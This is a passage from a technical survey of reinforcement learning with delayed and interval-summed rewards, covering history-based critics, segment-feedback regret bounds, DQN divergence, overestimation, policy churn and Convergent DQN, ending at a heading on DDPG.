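**Off-policy bias** comes from the mixture of old policies in the replay buffer. The shift from 1.5 to 1.9 is a mild case, because it moves all the estimates together. A mixture can also distort the comparison between actions. Suppose half the stored episodes come from a policy that chose 1 with a probability of 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, and the other half come from a policy with these probabilities reversed. Half of all first actions are 1, but most episodes with a second action of 1 come from the second policy, which rarely chose 1 first. Only 18% of those episodes began with a 1, compared with 82% of the others. The critic therefore values a second action of 1 at 1.18 and a second action of 0 at 0.82, a difference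 of 0.36 when the true difference is 1.

If the first action were worth 2 points instead of 1, the estimates would be 1.36 and 1.64, and the controller would learn the wrong second action. Data from either policy alone would give the right answer. Monte Carlo returns from this mixed buffer misestimate the value of the first action in a similar way, because the first action predicts the second. They are reliable only when the data come from one policy, whereas adding the first action to the state works with any mixture that contains all four combinations of first and second actions.

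**Fixed-point bias** remains even if all the data come from the current policy. The tie at 1.5 is an example, and Han and colleagues construct a worse one. Each episode starts in state A or state B with equal chance and lasts two steps. From A, the controller can choose $a_0$, which gives a hidden reward of 0.01 and leads to state C, or $a_1$, which gives a hidden reward of 1 and leads to state D. From B, the only action gives a hidden reward of −1 and also leads to D. The second step gives no reward, and the controller receives the sum of the rewards at the end of the episode. It should choose $a_1$ in A because that action gives the larger reward.

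The critic sees a reward of 1 at D when the episode came through A, and −1 when it came through B. If the policy chooses $a_1$ with probability p, the average at D is

$$V(D) = \frac{p-1}{p+1}$$

which is never above zero. (The published proof gives ½(p − 1), which omits a normalising factor but has the same sign.) State C has a value of 0.01, so the critic always prefers $a_0$. A controller that starts with the best policy and occasionally tries $a_0$ will abandon it, and its average return falls from 0 to −0.495 before discounting. After that, nearly every visit to D comes from B, the estimate for D approaches −1, and $a_1$ looks even worse. Neither fresh data nor more exploration can correct this, because the critic blames $a_1$ for losses that B caused.

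The third fault is **high variance**. Suppose the hidden reward is 1 at every step and the interval is 20 steps long. The stored reward is 20 on one step in 20 and zero on the others, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, whereas prompt rewards would not vary. A critic that lacks information about its position in the interval has to treat this variation as noise. Adding the position to its input removes the noise when intervals have a fixed length, but it doesn't remove the two biases, since the critic in the two-action example already had that information.

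### A critic that remembers the interval

The remedy is to define the Q-value over everything that has happened since the interval began, including the current action:

$$Q^{\pi}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\gamma^{\,t_{i+1}-1-t}\, r(\tau_i) + \gamma^{\,t_{i+2}-1-t}\, r(\tau_{i+1}) + \dots \;\middle|\; h_t\right]$$

Here $h_t$ contains the states and actions from step $t_i$, the start of the current interval, through step $t$. The critic still learns by one-step bootstrapping. Its input grows by one state-action pair at each step and resets to an empty history when the interval ends.

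Han and colleagues prove that, for a table with one entry per history, this update has exactly one fixed point, the correct Q-value. The proof is the usual one for the Bellman equation, and it holds for any mixture of old policies, provided that every possible history appears in the data. This removes the first two faults. They also prove a policy improvement theorem, which states that choosing the best action under the new critic never makes the policy worse, but the theorem has a gap that matters when rewards are not simple sums.

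The number of histories is a practical obstacle. With two actions and 20 steps there are over a million action sequences, even before counting the states. Han and colleagues first used a recurrent network, which reads the history one step at a time and keeps a running summary. Such networks are slow to train, and errors in the critic pass straight into the actor's gradient. They therefore split the critic in two:

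$$Q(h_t) = H(h_{t-1}) + C(s_t, a_t)$$

The history part H covers any earlier steps of the interval, and the current part C covers the present state and action. In the two-action example, H can cover the first action and C the second. More generally, with sum-form rewards and no discounting, H can hold the rewards earned so far in the interval, so C is left to learn the ordinary Q-value that a critic with prompt rewards would learn.

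H does not depend on the current action, so it drops out of the actor's gradient, leaving only C. The actor's updates therefore no longer vary with what happened earlier in the interval. Han and colleagues measured lower gradient variance with the split than with the recurrent critic.

H and C could divide the value badly, for example if H absorbed information that C needs. An extra loss term discourages this by training H to predict an interval's reward from the complete interval. Removing the term hurt performance most on two of the four simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, and the term mattered more when H was a complex network.

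### Results on simulated robots

The main tests used four simulated robots that learn to run or hop: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. Han and colleagues added up the standard per-step rewards and gave the agent only the total at the end of each interval. They report scores averaged over the four robots, relative to a SAC agent that receives a reward at every step.

| Interval length | Plain SAC | Recurrent history critic, no split | Split, H a sum of single-step terms | Split, H a recurrent network |
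|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 15 to 20, random | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.17 | not run | 0.87 | not run |

Plain SAC loses more performance as the intervals grow, while the split critic loses little. The unsplit history critic (middle columns) also removes both biases in theory, yet it did little or no better than SAC at fixed interval lengths of 10 and 20. Most of the improvement came from the split, which makes the critic easier to train. The experiment therefore does not show how much of SAC's loss comes from bias and how much from noise. The biases are probably milder here than in the two-action example, because a robot's speed and posture carry some information about its earlier actions.

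Han and colleagues also tested a critic that added up one learned term per step, using the same function for past and current steps. It did worse than the recurrent critic, which shows that the current step needs its own function. In a sum-form task, a past step contributes only its own reward to the Q-value, while the current step contributes its reward and everything that follows from it, so one function can't represent both.

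They also tested rewards that arrive a further 5 or 10 steps late, so that each reward covers part of the previous interval. This is like a daily heating bill that arrives some hours after the day ends. The split critic still had the best average score of the methods compared.

The comparison methods on 20-step intervals were RUDDER; LIRPG, which learns an additional reward; and a version of SAC that uses smoothed rewards from past trajectories. RUDDER and LIRPG learned slowly on all five tasks, which now included a reaching arm. Han and colleagues attribute this to PPO, which both methods use and which cannot reuse old data. The comparison is therefore partly between off-policy and on-policy learning, and provides little evidence about how well RUDDER assigns credit. The smoothed version of SAC did well on Hopper but badly on Ant, Walker2d and the arm.

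An independent retest gave less favourable results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the published code on whole episodes and on intervals of 5 to 500 steps, which they call bags. The split critic did well only on the shorter bags. In another test, bag length varied from 25 to 200 steps, and neighbouring bags could overlap or leave gaps. The split critic scored 107 on Ant and 511 on Hopper, while plain SAC scored 1 and 318. The best method, which divides each reward among the steps in its bag, scored 5,123 and 3,500.

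Some of this gap reflects a harder test. Han and colleagues stopped at 60 steps, and their basic model assumes that each interval begins where the last one ends. But in Tang and colleagues' adaptation, the smoothed version of SAC scored 4,145 on Walker2d, where it had failed in the original comparison, while the split critic scored 309. The ranking of these methods evidently depends a good deal on the implementation and on how the intervals are drawn.

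### When the best action depends on the past

If past-invariance fails, even a perfect critic does not guarantee an optimal policy. Han and colleagues give an example in which the start state sets the first action to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller then chooses the second action in a state that does not record the first, and earns 1 if the two differ. A policy that remembers the first action can always earn 1, but a policy without memory earns 0.5 on average, whatever it does. The split critic cannot represent the values either, because the advantage of choosing 1 over 0 is +1 if the first action was 0 and −1 if it was 1, and C can hold only one number for both cases.

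A second example shows that even past-invariance doesn't guarantee that the policy can do without memory. Chance first sets a multiplier of 10 or 0.1. The controller then chooses +1 or −1 and receives the product. Choosing +1 ends the episode, and choosing −1 leads to a further reward of 5 in the next interval. The condition holds, because +1 always earns more within the interval. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

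| Multiplier | Total for +1 | Total for −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

The best policy picks +1 after a 10 and −1 after a 0.1, and averages 7.45. The best policy without memory picks +1 every time and averages 5.05.

Han and colleagues present this as an unusual case in which their policies are suboptimal. It also contradicts a step in their policy improvement theorem. They state that under past-invariance the history critic ranks the actions in a given state the same way for every history, so the controller can use any history to choose its next policy. Here the rankings are opposite, so a controller that always picks +1 and then updates its policy using the history with multiplier 0.1 will switch to −1, lowering its average return from 5.05 to −0.05.

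The proof fails because past-invariance determines which of two endings earns more but not by how much, and later rewards can outweigh a small difference. A stricter condition defined in the paper's appendix repairs the proof by requiring the difference in reward between two endings to be the same after every beginning. Sum-form rewards satisfy this condition, so the theorem applies to the main robot tasks.

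Rewards that break the stricter condition may still be learnable. The split critic beat plain SAC and the recurrent critic both when the interval's reward was ten times the largest per-step reward and when it grew with the square of the average. In both cases, an earlier step can change how much a later one matters but never reverses which of two endings is better. Tang and colleagues, however, tried several complex reward structures and concluded that the earlier methods they tested work only when the reward is a sum.

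### A smaller memory

A designer who knows what the reward depends on can often add a small record of it to the state and keep an ordinary critic. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. Adding one bit that records whether an order is open makes that reward Markov. One bit is also enough for the reward for two different actions, where it records the first action. The policy can read the bit too, so this also solves the problem that the memoryless policies could not.

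Reward machines generalise the idea. They are small automata that change state when certain events occur and output rewards based on those changes, and the controller adds the automaton's current state to its own state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards, using a mining task in which the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the market, and the reward varies with the purity of the ore. When signals lag by a known number of steps, controllers need to record the list of pending actions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) treats the loss of the Markov property as the central difficulty in this case too.

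For the daily heating bill, a record of all the settings would have to distinguish 6²³ possible sequences by the last hour. If the house has an electricity meter, a single running total of the day's cost and comfort penalties could replace that record. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder version of this problem in mobile health, where an app makes several activity suggestions a day and one daily reward measures how committed the user was to being active. Earlier suggestions also affect how the user responds to later ones, so even the transitions within a day are not Markov.

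### How much information a single total contains

Recent theory suggests that an agent can learn nearly as quickly from the sum of its rewards over an interval as from a reward at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode of H steps into m equal segments, with one observation at the end of each. When that observation is the noisy sum of the segment's rewards, the best achievable regret, which is the total reward a learner gives up compared with the best policy, hardly depends on m. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to large state spaces in which rewards are linear in d known features. With known transition probabilities, the regret over K episodes grows as $d\sqrt{HK}$, up to logarithmic factors, whether the learner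 receives one total per episode or a reward at every step.

These algorithms treat each total as an equation. In the two-action example, an episode with actions 1 and 0 and a reward of 1 shows that the first action is worth 1, and an episode with actions 0 and 1 shows the same for the second. The stored episodes already contained this information, but the one-step critic discarded it. The episodes must vary, because if the two actions were always equal, more data would not separate their effects. Du and colleagues' algorithm for sums therefore begins by choosing policies that spread the data well. The theory covers tables and linear models, so it offers no guarantee for a deep network. It also assumes that hidden per-step rewards exist, so it offers none for cases such as a reward for taking two different actions.

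A yes-or-no verdict on each segment is a different matter. The regret then includes a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest per-step reward. In both papers, the probability of a "yes" follows an S-shaped curve in the segment's total reward. Over a long segment the total can lie far out on the flat part of the curve, where good and bad behaviour produce almost the same verdict. Suppose the occupants of the house only report whether they were satisfied, and $r_{\max}$ is 1. One verdict per 24-hour day gives a factor of about 163,000, and four verdicts a day reduce it to about 20. Lower bounds in both papers show that some exponential factor of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. Liu and colleagues also asked whether it would help to choose the segment boundaries according to what happened in the episode, and found that equal segments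 gave the best bound.

Policy optimisation can also work from episode totals alone. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) replaces the Q-value with a "U-function", the expected loss of the whole episode given a certain action in a certain state. When the dynamics are unknown, its regret bound matches the best known one for policy optimisation with a loss at every step. In the two-action example, the U-value of the second action is $a_2 + p$, the same value the faulty critic learned. The p term does no harm here, because it is the same for both second actions under a single policy, and the method estimates the first action's U-value from complete episodes instead of bootstrapping from the second action's.

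All of these methods need a record of the states and actions that led to each total. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues that worst-case regret grows exponentially with episode length when the learner sees only the total.

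## DQN's inflated values and shifting policies on Atari games

DQN usually runs with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so a reward 200 steps away keeps 13% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. For such rewards to influence the controller's choices, the designer has to raise γ. On Atari games, Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, raised it as high as 0.9998, at which a reward 500 steps away keeps 90% of its weight. However, a higher discount factor also makes value estimates less stable.

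### What a higher discount factor costs

Each pass of the Bellman equation shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. This contraction steadies TD learning, but it weakens as γ approaches 1. Because a network never fits its targets exactly, the last column below assumes that each pass also adds a new error of up to 0.01. These errors can accumulate to 0.01/(1 − γ).

| γ | Weight left after 500 steps | Passes needed to halve an error | Largest accumulated error |
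|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10⁻²³ | 7 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 61% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9998 | 90% | 3,466 | 50 |

A neural network adds a further complication, because training it on one state also changes its estimates for other states. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, calculated how much of this a Q-learning update can tolerate. Let $K_{ij}$ measure how strongly training on state-action pair j moves the estimate for pair i, and let $\rho_j$ be the share of pair j in the replay buffer. For a linear approximator and a small enough step size, the update is certain to be a contraction if every pair i satisfies

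$$\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_j\,|K_{ij}|}{\rho_i\,K_{ii}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

The left side is the combined influence of all other pairs relative to the pair's own influence. It can be at most 5% at γ = 0.9, 0.5% at 0.99 and 0.01% at 0.9998. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and networks that violate it often learn well anyway. The condition still shows a conflict when rewards are delayed, because generalising between states can carry a late reward back to early states quickly, but a high discount factor reduces the amount of generalisation that is certain to be safe.

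### The deadly triad

DQN uses function approximation, which means it computes values from shared weights instead of storing each one separately. It also uses bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, named this combination the "deadly triad". It can make value estimates grow without limit, as a small example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows.

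The example has two states and one weight w. The value estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second, which usually leads back to itself until the episode ends. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. A TD update at the first state changes the weight by an amount proportional to

$$0 + \gamma\cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

If γ is above ½, this moves w away from zero, whether w is positive or negative. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update, or about 11,000-fold in 100 updates. Each update moves the first estimate toward its target, but the shared weight moves the target nearly twice as far.

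Updates at the second state move the weight w back toward zero. Suppose the episode has a 10% chance of ending at each step there. An agent that learns from each step as it occurs then makes an average of ten updates at the second state for each one at the first, and w shrinks to zero. If a replay buffer instead supplies both states equally often, the combined update is proportional to (5.6γ − 5)w, so w shrinks when the discount factor γ is below 0.893 and diverges when γ is higher, such as 0.99.

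In this example, removing any one of the three components solves the problem. Separate table entries would stop the first update from moving its own target, full returns would pull w straight to zero, and on-policy data would restore the right proportions. However, on-policy data does not work in every case. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that with such data, the controller's current values determine which data it trains on next, and cites an example where this also led to divergence.

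A target network slows the divergence here but doesn't prevent it. If DQN trains only on the first state until its estimate matches each target, w grows by a factor of 1.98 between refreshes of the target network, and by a factor of more than 900 over ten refreshes.

Wang and Ueda give a version of the same condition for networks. The TD error grows exponentially if

$$\gamma\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\cdot\nabla_\theta \max_{a'}Q(s',a') \;>\; \lVert\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\rVert^2$$

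always holds and nothing else constrains the value of the next state. In the two-state example, the gradients are 1 and 2, which gives 2γ > 1 again. Consecutive states usually look alike to a network, so their gradients are similar and the discount factor can decide the outcome. Suppose the next state's gradient points in the same direction and is 5% longer. The left side is then 0.945 times the right side at γ = 0.9 and 1.04 times at γ = 0.99, so the error shrinks in the first case and grows in the second.

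### How often DQN's values diverge

To find out how common this is, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They combined four kinds of update target, three look-ahead lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay buffer, for a total of 336 settings. They ran each setting three times per game, making more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. With γ = 0.99, no return could exceed 100 in absolute value, so they counted any larger estimate as soft divergence.

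The four targets differ in which network picks the best next action and which network evaluates it. The "current" network is the one being trained.

| Target | Picks the action | Evaluates it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (standard DQN) | target network | target network | one of the two lowest rates |
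| Double Q-learning | current network | target network | about 10% |

No run produced unbounded values. The two-state example suggests why values can recover. When Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second trainable weight u, making the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values at first seemed to diverge but then returned to zero. A deep network has many more weights that training can adjust to correct its estimates.

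Longer look-ahead had the largest effect. One-step Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs, compared with 21% for ten-step Q-learning. A ten-step target multiplies the bootstrapped value by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which restores some of the contraction without discounting later rewards more heavily.

Q-learning showed soft divergence in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can represent states more separately. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed at about 10% for all sizes. The larger networks still achieved better scores.

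Prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large TD errors more often, made the data more off-policy. As prioritisation became stronger, the rate rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Giving the over-sampled transitions less weight in the update reduced this effect somewhat.

Runs with soft divergence generally scored worse, but some Q-learning runs had estimates around 1,000 and still played fairly well. The controller only has to rank actions correctly, and it can do that with inflated values. The setting with the best median score used the plain Q-learning target, the least stable of the four targets, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

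Van Hasselt and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 and did not vary the delay of the rewards. Their results show how often DQN's estimates become impossible on ordinary Atari games, but provide no evidence that a longer delay makes this more frequent. Their threshold also misses milder errors. An estimate of 80 where the true value is 5 would not count, because it is below 100, the value of earning the maximum reward at every step.

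### Why the maximum is too high

Value estimates can also be too high without diverging. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate then exceeds zero by 1.54σ on average. The average excess is 0.56σ with two actions and 1.82σ with the Atari console's 18 joystick actions.

Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so the previous state's estimate is also too high, and bootstrapping passes the error further back. If every state in a very long episode has ten equally good actions, the excess e at each state settles where

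$$e = \gamma\,(e + 1.54\,\sigma), \qquad e = \frac{1.54\,\gamma\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

This is about 14σ at γ = 0.9 and 152σ at γ = 0.99. These figures are a worst case, because real actions usually differ in value and their errors are not independent, but the same noise inflates value estimates more when the discount factor is higher.

Overestimation harms the controller's choices when the errors are uneven, because poorly known actions then look attractive. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the controller would still choose correctly. Achiam and colleagues describe how uneven errors can create a feedback loop. The controller can estimate the values of actions missing from the replay buffer only by generalising from recorded ones. If those estimates are slightly too high, they raise the targets for recorded actions, and generalisation then raises the estimates for the missing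 actions again. In ordinary use, the controller would eventually try an overrated action and the result would correct its estimate, but this correction is slow when the consequences arrive hundreds of steps later.

Double Q-learning addresses the overestimation by keeping two value functions. To update $Q_1$, the algorithm lets $Q_1$ pick the next action b but takes that action's value from $Q_2$:

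$$b = \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a'), \qquad \text{target} = r + \gamma\,Q_2(s',b)$$

The two functions swap roles at random. In the ten-action example, the action that $Q_1$ picks has an unusually high error in $Q_1$, but its error in $Q_2$ averages zero, so the bias disappears. When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the best action's value, because $Q_1$ sometimes picks a worse one.

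*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted the idea to DQN by using the existing target network as the second value function. This version, Double DQN, reduced overestimation on Atari and made learning more reliable. However, the target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Nagarajan, White and Machado compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns it obtained and found overestimation in all 57 games except Montezuma's Revenge.

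Their own agent comes closer to the original method. It trains two value functions on different samples and uses each to evaluate the actions selected by the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. The interquartile mean of its scores, which averages the middle half of the results, was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

Reducing overestimation further lowered the scores. In the main version, the two value functions share all layers except the last. Giving each function its own network produced frequent underestimation and reduced the advantage over Double DQN to 23%. Adding separate replay buffers lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed performance. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that measures to separate the two functions also affect how well the networks learn, so the designer has to balance separation against learning.

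They also stabilised training by refreshing the target network only every 7,500 updates, a setting taken from the tuned version of Double DQN. At that rate, a reward at the end of a 100-step chain would take about 750,000 updates to affect the first state's estimated value, unless the network generalises. A setting that steadies the values can therefore also slow learning from delayed rewards.

### Policies that keep switching

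DQN can also fail to settle even when its value estimates stay within reasonable limits. The controller favors the action with the highest estimate, so when two estimates are close, a small change in either can switch which action it favors. It then visits different states and collects different data, which changes the estimates again.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example of this with no randomness and no bootstrapping. The controller chooses left or right, then has no choice in the two steps that follow. The left path gives rewards of −1 and then 1, for a total of 0, and the right path gives −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The value function has too few weights to tell all the states apart. It uses one number for both the first left state and the last right state, and another for both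 the first right state and the last left state.

The algorithm calculates the exact returns along its current path, then switches to whichever path looks better. On the left path, the first state is worth 0 and the last is worth 1. The first state on the right shares its estimate with the last state on the left, so it also appears to be worth 1, and the algorithm switches to the right. There, the first state is worth 2 and the last is worth 3. The first state on the left shares its estimate with the last state on the right, so it now appears to be worth 3, and the algorithm switches back. Its return alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

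Young and Sutton then changed the order of the rewards without changing the totals:

| Left path (total 0) | Right path (total 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | −1, then 3 | switches between the paths for ever |
| 1, then −1 | 3, then −1 | settles on either path, depending on the initial policy |
| 1, then −1 | −1, then 3 | always settles on the left path |

In the last row, the controller always ends up with the worse policy, although the value function could represent the better policy's values exactly. The timing of the rewards alone determines whether it oscillates, gets stuck or has a chance of succeeding. Longer returns cannot help, since the algorithm already uses complete ones. The problem arises because the controller evaluates the path it did not take using a different state's value. Young and Sutton found that the same problem can occur with neural networks, although these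 can usually distinguish more states than the two numbers in this example can.

Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that such oscillation is bounded for SARSA(0), an algorithm that resembles Q-learning but bootstraps from the next action the agent takes instead of the one with the highest estimated value. In the version Gordon studied, the policy stays fixed during each episode and the values are linear in the weights. Within an episode, the updates pull the weights towards the solution for the current policy, but the next episode may have a different policy and so a different solution. Because there are finitely many policies, all the solutions lie in a bounded region, and the weights end up moving around inside it.

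Gordon calls this behaviour chattering. The weights cannot diverge, but they may never settle. He notes that his bound is too loose to show that the values are useful. According to *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), the chattering can remain even if the learning rate decays.

A more flexible value function does not guarantee a good result. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) ran a linear version of DQN, with a replay buffer and a target network, on a problem with two states and two actions. The value function could represent the correct values exactly, and the initial policy was the best one apart from some random exploration. Of three runs from this starting point, one returned to the best policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one ended up oscillating between two worse policies.

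Their explanation divides the possible weights into regions, one for each policy the values can imply. Within a region, the average update points steadily towards one solution. If that solution lies inside the region, the weights settle there, even when the policy is poor. If the updates on each side of a border point across it, the weights stay near the border and the policy keeps switching, however small the steps become. Neither problem occurs when the values are stored in a table.

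### Policy churn

In deep networks, the preferred action changes far more often than most researchers had assumed. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changed the highest-valued action in states from the replay buffer. On 15 Atari games, this happened in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. They had also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the best action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000 updates, but the experiments showed that it takes about one.

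Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. It keeps changing after the score stops improving. Schaul and colleagues found that each update late in training still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal.

The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained on a fixed set of data, so the changing policy was not the main source. It also stayed high when they replaced bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns. It fell sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained a linear output layer. They conclude that churn probably comes from noisy updates combined with a deep network in which every update can affect all states and actions.

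They doubt that churn is the same as chattering. Chattering arises when a value function cannot represent the values it needs to, but wider and deeper networks, which can represent more, showed more churn. Many of the changes in action are harmless. For example, a falling Atari character may fall the same way whichever button the agent presses. A high churn rate therefore doesn't mean that the return will oscillate.

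Churn is more likely when the differences between action values are small, and delayed rewards can make them small. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 200 steps ahead and one action wastes one step. At γ = 0.99, the two actions are worth 0.1340 and 0.1326, a difference of 1%. At γ = 0.9998, they are worth 0.9608 and 0.9606, a difference of 0.02%, so a network has to be far more accurate to rank them correctly. One wrong choice in the second case lowers the return only slightly, but a controller that keeps making such choices may reach the reward very late.

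Schaul and colleagues found that Advantage Learning, which lowers the values of inferior actions to widen their gap from the best action, substantially reduced churn. They did not test different reward delays.

Churn also complicates multi-step returns, the main tool for carrying late rewards back quickly. Some off-policy methods cut a stored sequence short where its actions no longer match the current policy. If the preferred action differs in 10% of states, independently at each step, only about 0.5% of stored sequences would match for 50 steps. Schaul and colleagues suggest this may be why multi-step returns without this correction often work surprisingly well.

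Suppressing churn entirely can hurt performance because the agent also explores through it. Double DQN still learned many games with no deliberate random actions after an initial phase. Schaul and colleagues then also made the agent act from its target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames. This left the agent with neither churn nor random actions to vary its behaviour, and its performance collapsed in most games.

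*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) distinguishes value churn from policy churn. Value churn is an unintended change in the value estimates for states outside the training batch, and policy churn is an unintended change in the actions chosen in those states. Each can increase the other, because changed values alter the policy, and the altered policy changes the target values for the next updates.

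Nagarajan and colleagues found more recent evidence that updating less often can help. Their agent updates its networks every eight steps, while DQN updates every four. When they doubled the frequency to match DQN, performance fell. They reason that each update can change the policy considerably, so fewer updates give the replay buffer more data from each policy and make the learning problem more stationary. However, halving the frequency did not improve Double DQN, so updating less often doesn't help every agent.

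### Convergent DQN

Wang and Ueda designed a version of DQN whose loss cannot increase when the target network changes. It uses two squared errors for each transition. The first is DQN's usual loss, with a target from the target network's weights θ⁻. The second uses the current weights θ in both places:

$$\ell_{\text{Bellman}} = \left(Q_\theta(s,a) - r - \gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\theta}(s',a')\right)^2$$

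Convergent DQN computes two errors for each transition, one using the target network's parameters θ⁻ and one using only the current parameters θ, and minimises the average of the larger error. When the target network refreshes, θ⁻ is set to θ, so the first error becomes equal to the second. The larger error was already at least as high as the second, so the refresh cannot raise the loss. If training also lowers the loss between refreshes, the loss never increases on a fixed set of data.

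The guarantee applies to the loss, not to the accuracy of the values, as the two-state example shows. Suppose the data again contain only the first state, and both networks start with w = 1. The first error is smallest at w = 1.98 and the second at w = 0, but the larger of the two is smallest at w = 1. The weight therefore never moves, so Convergent DQN stops the divergence but leaves the estimate wrong.

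An older method called residual gradient minimises the second error alone, which would also prevent divergence. Wang and Ueda show that it is particularly unsuitable for delayed rewards. On a chain of N steps, its learning time grows with N², while Q-learning's grows with N. It also lets the agent satisfy the Bellman equation by lowering the next state's value instead of raising the current one. With γ = 0.99, an unexpected reward of 1 raises the current estimate by about 0.505 and lowers the next by about 0.500, so the reward hardly raises the values overall. On Pong and Space Invaders, the method learned almost nothing even though its loss was much smaller than DQN's, so a low loss is poor evidence that a controller has learned its task.

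Convergent DQN performed about as well as DQN on those two games, but it did better when the data were incomplete. Wang and Ueda randomly discarded half of the transitions in Space Invaders, so DQN often bootstrapped from states whose own outcomes were missing. DQN diverged, while convergent DQN learned only slightly more slowly than before. DQN also diverged when new transitions in a full buffer replaced random old ones instead of the oldest. A controller that trains on logs with gaps could face a similar problem.

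The tests most relevant to long delays used harder Atari games, with γ between 0.99 and 0.9998 depending on how often rewards appeared. All the DQN agents showed significant instability or divergence. Convergent DQN learned several of the games and benefited most from a high discount factor in Skiing, Private Eye and Venture. In Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run, convergent DQN set a record test score at the time. Wang and Ueda also rescaled the values and adjusted γ for each game, so convergent DQN's loss function alone doesn't explain the record. The comparison with DQN still supports their claim that a high γ can make DQN unstable.

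A higher discount factor did not always improve the score, even when learning was stable. A higher factor requires the agent to predict distant rewards that may be irrelevant to its current choice. Wang and Ueda found that when the factor exceeded 0.9999, ordinary training noise became about as large as the differences the agent had to learn, and progress could stop.

Random transitions are a more serious limitation for a controller that faces weather or changing demand. Suppose a state leads with equal chance to a good state, which earns 1, or a bad state, which earns 0. With no discounting, the correct values for the first, good and bad states are 0.5, 1 and 0. Minimising the second error alone gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because moving the good and bad states' values closer together reduces the error at the first state. Convergent DQN uses this error whenever it is the larger of the two,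 so its values can have some of the same bias.

Convergent DQN can still work on problems with random outcomes. Wang (2022), in *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom*, used it to cool simulated quantum systems, where each measurement has a random result. On a type of oscillator, DQN did not diverge, but its final performance varied widely between runs. Convergent DQN quickly approached DQN's best performance and barely varied between runs. On a trapped rotating rod, both methods learned to cool the system about as well as a standard control method.

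Achiam and colleagues wrote in 2019 that standard DQN had no known convergence guarantee. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) proves that DQN with random exploration converges to the optimal Q-values under certain conditions. The guarantee holds within a limited radius of convergence, and gradually reducing the share of random actions enlarges that radius.

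## DDPG stuck on a task with one easy reward

DDPG's critic relies on the actor to supply the next action, and the actor relies on the slope of the critic's estimates to improve. Because of this mutual dependence, both networks can stop changing while the return stays at zero, a failure that DQN does not have. Matheron and colleagues found this failure in a task about as simple as a control problem can be.

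### A task that one small step solves

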